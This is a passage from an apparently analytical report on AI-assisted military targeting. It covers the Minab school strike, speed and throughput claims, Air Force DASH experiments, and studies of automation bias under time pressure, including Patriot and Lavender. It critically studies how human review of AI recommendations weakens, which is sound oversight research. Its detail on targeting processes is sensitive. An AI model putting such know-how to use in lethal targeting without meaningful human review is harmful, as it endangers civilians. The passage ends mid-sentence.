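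Staff were also working fast, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that staff using Maven did in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site, and Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. The Los Angeles Times account does not establish whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

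How much AI contributed is still unsettled. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also said that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

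Bloomberg's sources later said that some staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. They said the site went into Maven with its old classification and "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That wording leaves it unclear whether the software or its users recommended the site. EconoTimes wrote in its summary that Maven itself recommended it. Palantir denies that there is any evidence of a fault in its software and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data.

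None of these accounts establishes that an AI system chose the school on its own, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also notes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. The reported cause is outdated intelligence, and reliance on AI may have contributed. The accounts also don't describe language-model agents passing the error to one another. The Minab strike is evidence that an old record can remain uncorrected in a process shared by people and software, and a multi-agent system that used the same database would receive the same record.

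Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well the functions work without knowing how many anomalies they missed.

Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report that draws on The Atlantic.

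## How much faster decisions become

Most public claims about speed leave out when the timing starts and stops. Examples are the promise that Agent Network will give options "within seconds" and the Minab officials' claim that minutes of work had replaced hours.

### What the clock measures

Each target has four intervals to time: detection to report, report to recommendation, recommendation to approval, and approval to strike. Suppose the commander in the launcher example approves the attack at 06:40 and the weapon arrives at 07:00.

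| Interval | Times | Minutes | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to report | 05:40 to 05:49 | 9 | Receiving the image, running the detector, comparing earlier images |
| Report to recommendation | 05:49 to 06:12 | 23 | Mostly waiting for the drone |
| Recommendation to approval | 06:12 to 06:40 | 28 | Validation, legal advice, estimate of civilian harm |
| Approval to strike | 06:40 to 07:00 | 20 | Orders, flight to the wood, final checks |

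The whole process took 80 minutes. A supplier could still advertise a two-minute recommendation by counting only from 06:10, when the drone's video arrived. Faster software would barely shorten the second interval, because the orchestrator spent 18 of its 23 minutes waiting for an officer to release the drone and for the drone to arrive.

Officials often report throughput instead, the number of targets a force handles in a given period. Throughput can be high even when each target takes a long time. If staff spend three days preparing each target and have 3,000 in preparation at once, they finish 1,000 a day. Other claims are about staffing, but a small team may take just as long over each target as the large team it replaced.

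### What officials have claimed

| Claim | Who made it | What it covers | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours or days become seconds | Adm. Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command | Unnamed processes before the final decision | None |
| Options "within seconds" (Agent Network) | The Pentagon | Apparently report to recommendation | None |
| Tenfold faster with computer vision, and fivefold more with language models | An anonymous NGA official | "Targeting speed", with no interval given | None |
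| 1,000 decisions an hour | US Army leaders | Throughput | None, as this is a goal |
| About 20 people match a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco | Staffing | Interviews and an observed exercise |
| More than 1,000 targets every 24 hours | Gen. Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor | Throughput | Strike counts, which match it for one day |

Cooper said on 11 March 2026, during the war with Iran, that AI tools can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into ...". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported the claim, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the full passage. Cooper also said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, so the seconds cannot include the time people take to approve a strike. Software might well search a week of satellite images in seconds when analysts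 needed hours, but the headquarters could still take all morning to decide about one vehicle.

The figure of 1,000 an hour comes from Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps. She describes a hope among army leaders that firing units will make that many "high-quality decisions", including decisions to dismiss targets. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Later accounts sometimes misreport the figure as a rate of recommendations.

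Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, had already matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with a targeting cell of roughly 20. Her team studied how the corps developed the software, interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watching one development exercise. She considers the details of the software's use unsuitable for publication, so she gives no target numbers, times or error rates for either cell. The corps was also firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

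CSIS and CSET have both repeated the comparison in 2026. Neither adds any evidence of its own.

CSIS also calls the first day of strikes on Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, without giving the earlier number. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, the two claims are hard to reconcile, because American forces would have hit more than 500 in a day without Maven. He may have been counting aircraft or munitions, in which case the claims do not conflict.

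CSIS takes the anonymous official's two multipliers from Manson's book. If both applied to the same work, they could be multiplied together, making targeting 50 times faster and cutting a ten-hour process to 12 minutes. But one may apply to finding vehicles in images and the other to writing reports, in which case multiplying them would exaggerate the gain.

### The target counts from Iran

US forces began their attack at 1:15 a.m. on 28 February 2026. Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals, most of them rounded or given as "more than". The last two columns below are calculated from those totals.

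| Time since the start | Total targets struck | Added since the previous count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | 1,250 | 250 | 250 |
| 72 hours | 1,700 | 450 | 450 |
| About 4 days | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 4,000 | About 440 |
| To 6 April | 13,000 | 7,000 | Just under 300 |

The first-day figure is from Bloomberg. The next two are from Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) and Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026), which both cite CENTCOM. The 13-day figure is from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and the last is from CENTCOM's 6 April edition.

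Accounts of the total for the first four days differ slightly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose. Israel National News quotes Cooper as saying "nearly 2,000 targets" in less than 100 hours. Rounding could explain that difference, but not the fall from about 1,000 targets on the first day to about 250 on the second. The most likely reason for the fall is that staff had prepared most of the first day's targets before the war, as armed forces normally do for a planned attack. If so, the first-day total shows how many strikes the force could carry out at once, but little about how long staff took to choose each target.

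Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Kurilla said his command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. No later period in the table comes near that rate. This does not disprove a claim about capacity, since the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many targets remain. However, Kurilla was assessing his own work, and he had championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps before he led Central Command.

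None of these totals measures the quality of the decisions. The school in Minab is presumably among the first day's 1,000. To judge quality, an outsider would need to know how many of the objects were what staff thought they were, and how many proposed targets staff rejected.

### The Air Force's experiments

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force has divided command into 52 kinds of decision, and each of the 2025 experiments covered one of them.

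*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews first worked through a simulated battle with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Assessors compared the results. Because the crews used the software second, part of the improvement may come from practice.

| Experiment | Task | Without the new software | With it | Share judged workable |
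|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, spring 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible and permitted | No time published | Average decision time seven times shorter | Errors on a par with people's |
| Second, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one company |
| Third, September 2025 | Draw up a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
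| Combined, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | Not published |

In the second experiment, the speed figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. A general on the project gave the times in the table to Breaking Defense for *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per option. It was 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Col. John Ohlund, who runs the experiments, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), but didn't explain how his team had calculated the figure.

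Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people were. In one case, though, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and correcting one algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. The general said the errors were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. The software ranked its solutions, and a hurried officer would probably read only the first few, so the ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

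In the third experiment, the software appeared to outperform people on both speed and quality. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that recommendations came "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent or more, so the two figures probably come from different comparisons. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for people's typical performance, so a fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average of each.

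Ohlund described other limits of the experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under pressure and gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and cyber operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the software retained but people tended to forget. Before timing began, the company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance, which a headquarters would have to do again whenever the guidance or the weapons changed. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit could carry out.

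The May 2026 experiment, MASH, is the closest to the multi-agent designs described earlier. An orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory connected three tools from different companies, so that the output of one became the input of the next. The gain in the table is a captain's description of his own team's work compared with the previous week, and the team had also had an extra week of practice by then. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was continuing.

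It is unclear how much of the path from sensor to recommendation MASH covered. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the first tool identified and categorised possible objects in the incoming information. But Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, defines the first task as recommending actions against a target, which means someone has already identified it. By that definition, the experiment left out the slow work of finding the launcher and distinguishing it from a lorry.

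A later DASH experiment measured every run as it happened. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports a significant acceleration but doesn't give times or the share of plans that were workable. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* gives a company figure, a 99 per cent success rate for Raft's software in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds, using simulated radar, chat and voice feeds. None of the Air Force accounts repeats that figure.

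The experiments are good evidence that software can produce options much faster than a crew can, but weaker evidence of the size of the gain. The Air Force ran the tests and reported the results itself, without giving the number of runs or the range of results. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News that the tools were "not perfect" but that participants preferred them to their current way of working (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*).

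The US Army took its own planning software, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California in July 2026. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the aim as cutting planning "from days or hours to seconds". The Army published that account during the exercise, and it contains no measured times.

### Why a hundredfold gain can become a threefold one

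Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a headquarters takes 10 hours from the first detection to a strike, and spends 70 per cent of that time searching for data and correlating reports. New software does this part 100 times faster, so the seven hours shrink to about four minutes. The other three hours remain, and the whole process becomes about 3.3 times faster. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law:

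overall gain = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the time that the software affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. With p = 0.7 and s = 100, the gain is 1/0.307, or about 3.3. Even if the search took no time, the gain would be only 1/0.3, which also rounds to 3.3.

To finish in 10 minutes, the headquarters would have to do the remaining three hours of work in less than six minutes. That work includes the review, the approval and the flight to the target. Some of it can go faster without loss, for instance if a program finds the relevant rules of engagement for the lawyer. But software can't shorten an aircraft's 15-minute flight, so any process that takes only minutes must either have a weapon nearby or spend very little time on review.

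Much larger gains are possible for narrower tasks. Drew Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data. If software did that part 100 times faster, their work as a whole would be about 25 times faster. This helps explain why an analyst and a commander can describe the same system so differently. The analyst may see a report arrive in minutes instead of hours, while the commander still waits three hours for the strike.

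Poor access to data can also prevent this gain. CSET concluded that AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions, but that the main obstacle was access to data. Much of the data the software would need exists only at individual units, in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

Faster recommendations can make each target wait longer for review. If agents produce 60 recommendations an hour and the staff can review 12, the queue grows by 48 every hour. After five hours, 240 recommendations are waiting, and the newest will reach a reviewer 20 hours later unless staff review it out of order, by which time a mobile launcher will have moved. The headquarters can add reviewers, discard low-ranked recommendations unread, or review each one faster. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes the US Army's overarching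 goal as human decisions "at machine speed", which favours faster review.

### The argument for speed

*AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, a Belfer Center article by two military fellows at Harvard, makes the general argument that a force that adapts too slowly can lose lives, battles and wars. Applied to targeting, the argument has three premises: some targets do not stay in one place for long, opponents are also getting faster, and the time saved allows more careful thought.

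The premise that targets are fleeting holds for the launcher. If its crew stays for 45 minutes, an 80-minute process fails and a 40-minute process may succeed, perhaps preventing a missile attack. Cutting a 10-hour process to three hours would not help, because the force would still be more than two hours late. The premise does not hold for every target. CENTCOM's fact sheets list headquarters buildings, intelligence sites and command centres alongside missile sites and ships. Buildings stay where they are, although the people and equipment inside may leave, and a force that waits can lose surprise. Checking the Minab site again before the war would not have let a fleeting target escape.

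There is less public evidence that opponents are speeding up. Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace people in deciding to strike, but the article gives no evidence beyond his statement. The Belfer article cites China's desire for technological superiority, which is weak evidence of how quickly Chinese staffs approve targets today. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the issue is how fast a country chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can risk not doing so. Even if opponents are faster, matching their speed may not always be the best response. Moving forces more often and hiding them better also deprives a fast opponent of targets, and decoys may work best against a headquarters that spends little time checking.

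Commanders can choose whether to use the saved time to think. Suppose a team has 10 hours and spends an hour on each target, 42 minutes searching and 18 minutes reviewing. If the search becomes 100 times faster, the team can review each of the same 10 targets for nearly an hour, or keep the 18-minute review and handle 32 targets. If 5 per cent of the approved targets are mistakes in both cases, handling 32 targets would produce 1.6 mistakes on average instead of 0.5. The team would have to cut its error rate to about 1.6 per cent to keep the average at 0.5.

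Officials mostly describe using the time saved to do more work. Ohlund said the output of the second DASH experiment lets commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". The captain at MASH described doing five or six tasks in the time of one, and Kurilla said that better data analysis had let the military conduct far more strikes, which then required more people to review targets. Frost, however, thinks the tools let leaders consider more options, and a Canadian officer in the third experiment hoped they would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". But no public data show staff spending longer on each target after they received AI tools.

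### When both sides speed up

The argument also covers only one side's decisions. If both sides shorten their targeting cycles, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first, and less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

In a tense dispute between two states, one side's agents might misread an exercise across the border as preparations for a missile attack and recommend striking the launchers. A new satellite image or a call between the two governments would correct the mistake, but either would take 40 minutes. If staff needed three hours to prepare and approve the strike, the correction would arrive in time. If they needed 10 minutes, it would arrive half an hour too late, and the other side's agents would already be recommending a response to a real attack. This could happen even if a person approved each strike using the best information available at the time.

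But speed could also make a crisis safer. The same software might find the evidence of an exercise sooner, and a commander who knows that the force can respond in minutes may feel able to wait. This benefit depends on the force being able to survive a first attack and on corrections arriving as fast as alarms. The second condition is harder to meet, because satellites can observe a site only when their orbits allow it and political leaders need time to reach one another. Armed forces could also use different speeds for different purposes, shooting down an incoming missile within seconds but allowing time for a phone call before a first strike across a border in peacetime.

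The Iran campaign does not settle this question, because it began with a planned attack and there is no public evidence that Iran had comparable software. Most of the published DASH results cover how quickly crews and software produced options and leave out how an opponent would react. Ohlund says the latest experiment focused on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, and that future experiments will continue this work. The Air Force has not said whether any scenario in these experiments ended in a war that neither side wanted.

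## How well people check recommendations under time pressure

Suppose a headquarters produced 1,000 recommendations an hour, in line with the US Army leaders' goal, and 20 reviewers shared them equally. Each reviewer would have 72 seconds per recommendation, or 36 seconds if two people had to see each one. This illustration assumes that reviewers never take a break, consult a colleague or wait for an image to load.

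In 72 seconds, someone reviewing the launcher could read the orchestrator's paragraph and look at the radar image. That would leave little time to open the drone video and the intercept log, or to find out whether the lorry driver was still nearby.

Higher volume and shorter attention both let more errors through, and their effects multiply. Suppose 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong:

| Recommendations an hour | Wrong recommendations | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
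|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 20 |

At the higher volume, reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors to let only one through, and they would have less time to check each recommendation. If the reviewers approve every sound recommendation, the share of approved targets that are mistakes also rises, from about 1 per cent in the first row to about 2 per cent in the last.

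Requiring two people to check each recommendation may not help much if the number of staff stays the same, because each person would have half as long to check it. Suppose one reviewer catches 40 per cent of errors in 36 seconds and 60 per cent in 72 seconds. Two reviewers with 36 seconds each would together catch 64 per cent if they missed errors independently, only slightly more than one reviewer with 72 seconds. They would catch fewer if one relied on the other's approval.

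These catch rates are invented, and no measured rates from a targeting headquarters appear to be public. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to wrong advice from a machine.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a reviewer approves a strike on a timber lorry that the system has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, staff might overlook a civilian driver because no agent reported one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

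Reviewers have little chance to catch omissions, because a review queue contains only what the agents have recommended. Omissions are also harder to study, and most of the experiments below test only errors of commission.

### Experiments with simulated military decisions

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reports an early test, from about 2004, involving the Tactical Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. After about 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students each used a printed table of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send to a new target. They did this once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked the three possible missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they also had a piece of intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account.

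The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students given a wrong ranking chose the right missile significantly less often than those given a correct one. They also took about as long to decide, so the conflict with the intelligence did not noticeably slow them down. The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder and caused some of the mistakes. The experiment posed a realistic targeting choice, but it was done on paper with students who made only two decisions each. Cummings and Guerlain still thought the result serious enough to leave recommendations out of their next prototype, which only listed the missiles that could reach the target.

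In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

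People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI makes people more willing to accept its advice, but a lot makes them more careful.

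But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The participants were also poor at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had good reason to accept help, but a trained imagery analyst should have a better basis for refusing it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The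 cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not show that their training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Adjusting for this statistically did not remove the gap. The cadets also took part three years after the public. None was yet an officer, and mistakes had no consequences for them.

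The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. Yet they count 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any advice from an algorithm. If the analysis included rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet, cadets who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

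*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

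| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, so haste does not explain these results. People who changed their answers had been less confident in them, so uncertainty explains the results at least in part. Participants never learned whether their earlier answers were right, like a headquarters that gets little reliable news about whom it has struck. Otherwise the task has little in common with targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues stress. Participants had to rely on their memory of the image, while reviewers in a headquarters can reopen it.

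### What time pressure adds

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure. Even Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds shortened the deadline and hid more of the aircraft at the same time.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested only 16 people, mostly MIT students. The participants had five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with an automatic planner. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes. This doubled the odds that people would use the planner more often but did not significantly change their overall scores. Because the planner never broke a firm rule, the experiment shows that people relied on it more under pressure, but not that they accepted more errors.

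In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face-recognition system that sometimes made errors. They followed its decisions more often when they had the least time. Its help improved their accuracy at every level of time pressure, and most of all at the highest. Their accuracy fell when the system was wrong, but the fall was not significantly greater under more pressure. The system made so few errors that the study could have missed a real difference.

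*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that tired people in an undersea threat-detection task became more confident in their false alarms. A headquarters that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure may therefore hear fewer doubts toward the end of a long shift.

### Do experts do better?

A study of doctors suggests that professional skill offers only partial protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8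 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

The participants were trained people doing their own job with the original image in front of them, so the study is more relevant to imagery analysts than most of the military simulations. But an error rate of 30 per cent is high, and the experiment did not test time pressure.

A system's good record can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still be safer overall. In the earlier example, suppose better software cut the share of wrong recommendations from 5 to 1 per cent, but reviewers became complacent and caught only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60. Eight errors an hour would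 get through instead of 20, although reviewers would be a much weaker check on the errors that remained.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically or wait for a person to confirm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and shot them down, killing three airmen. In a third incident the same year, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

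Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the Patriot errors partly to how the Army organised the work. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, so crews had reason to trust it. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified object.

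The Patriot case shows that trained soldiers in a real war can confirm a machine's mistake, which no experiment with students can establish, but it does not show how often this happens. A US government advisory board also found faults in the displays, software and operating procedures, so automation bias was only one cause. Patriot crews also had to consider that an incoming missile might kill them if they waited, whereas staff reviewing a parked vehicle can often ask for another look.

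### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, is the best-known case of alleged hasty review. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were not militants.

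At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could review 180 people in an hour. If the error rate was 10 per cent, 18 of them would be wrongly marked. Checking the person's sex would catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. It would not reveal that a man had the same name as a militant or was using a militant's old phone. More time would not have helped much if the reviewer still checked only the person's sex.

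The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It said its databases are tools for analysts, who must check independently that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also think that reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation and say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. If so, the mistakes came less from reviewers' haste than from a decision to accept weak evidence. Both explanations could be true, because a commander who lowers the required confidence also gives reviewers more names to check. Records of how long reviewers spent on each person, and how many they rejected, would help show how much each factor contributed, but the Israeli military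 has not published any.

### People also make mistakes without AI

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours. Analysts and commanders concluded that it carried explosives for an attack on the airport. The US then struck the car, killing the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Maven reportedly played no part in the operation.

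An Air Force inquiry attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. It also found that a child was visible in the video, though easy to miss, about two minutes before the missile launch. A program that searched every frame for people might have raised an alarm. Someone would still have had to act on it within those two minutes, and staff reportedly ignored repeated warnings before the strike in Minab.

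Eight hours of observation did not prevent the error, so more time is not enough if everyone starts from the same wrong assumption. A fair assessment of a decision-support system would therefore compare its errors with those of a well-run team working without it.

People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

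Some distrust appears in calmer settings too. A few of Boussemart's students refused to use the planner because they did not know its algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The person who scored best under high time pressure trusted the planner, accepted its plan and then improved two missile assignments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI and human advisers in military ethical decisions, many participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than behaviour would be, because people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them.

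Human review can make results worse. In the face-matching experiment, people helped by the system were less accurate than the system alone at every level of time pressure. This doesn't justify removing the reviewer from targeting, because staff must also judge things a detector doesn't measure, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. But how much a reviewer should rely on the system depends on how accurate it is in the case at hand, so a reviewer who has never seen the detector's error rate in woodland has to guess when to overrule it there.

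### When several agents agree

A multi-agent system gives the reviewer an explanation and several findings as well as a label, which should in principle make errors easier to spot. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, found that the features of an explanation that people trusted were different from those that predicted a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, and a reviewer with 72 seconds will probably get a simple one.

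Agreement can be just as misleading. In Holbrook's experiments, which used a single robot adviser, people who kept their first answer became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed, although its agreement was random. The quiz teams sometimes had conflicting advice and generally used it well. They missed 3.9 per cent of the chances to adopt a correct answer, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team missed the correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

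The closest test of separate sensor agents is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which showed people an AI's separate outputs from different kinds of data, along with its combined advice. The combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate outputs agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. People still followed the advice more often when the outputs agreed. The study cannot establish why, but it cites earlier work in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after researchers had told them to count only independent support. A label on the commander's display showing that two findings share a source might therefore have less effect than its designers expect.

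Experiments have found that when pieces of advice agree, people can rely on them more than the evidence warrants. No published experiment appears to have tested this with serving targeting staff, real sensor data and several language-model agents. Such staff may know more than earlier participants about how sensors fail together, but may also have less time to think about it.

In real targeting, agreement between detectors is often useful evidence. When two detectors make unrelated errors, a reviewer is right to spend less time on objects both have flagged and more on the conflicts. But if they make the same errors, this policy gives their shared false alarms the least scrutiny. The reviewer sees "confirmed by two sensors" in both cases unless the display shows what the findings are based on.

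## Whether approving a recommendation is making the decision

Suppose, in a variant of the launcher example, that the vehicle at the edge of the wood shows no sign of leaving and the commander has three hours, which is all the time the review needs. The commander opens the radar image and the drone video, questions the lawyer, orders a second estimate of civilian harm, and then approves the strike. Every item on the screen is accurate, but the vehicle is a lorry carrying a section of water pipe.

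The agents had made several choices before the recommendation arrived. The commander had asked for "launchers that threaten the airfield", and the orchestrator turned this into a search for long vehicles that had stopped near trees since the previous day. It sent the drone over the wood instead of the village, where the camera would have shown a trench half full of pipe. It also dropped a villager's report about the water company because the report mentioned no military activity.

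People use the word "decision" for three things that come apart in this case:

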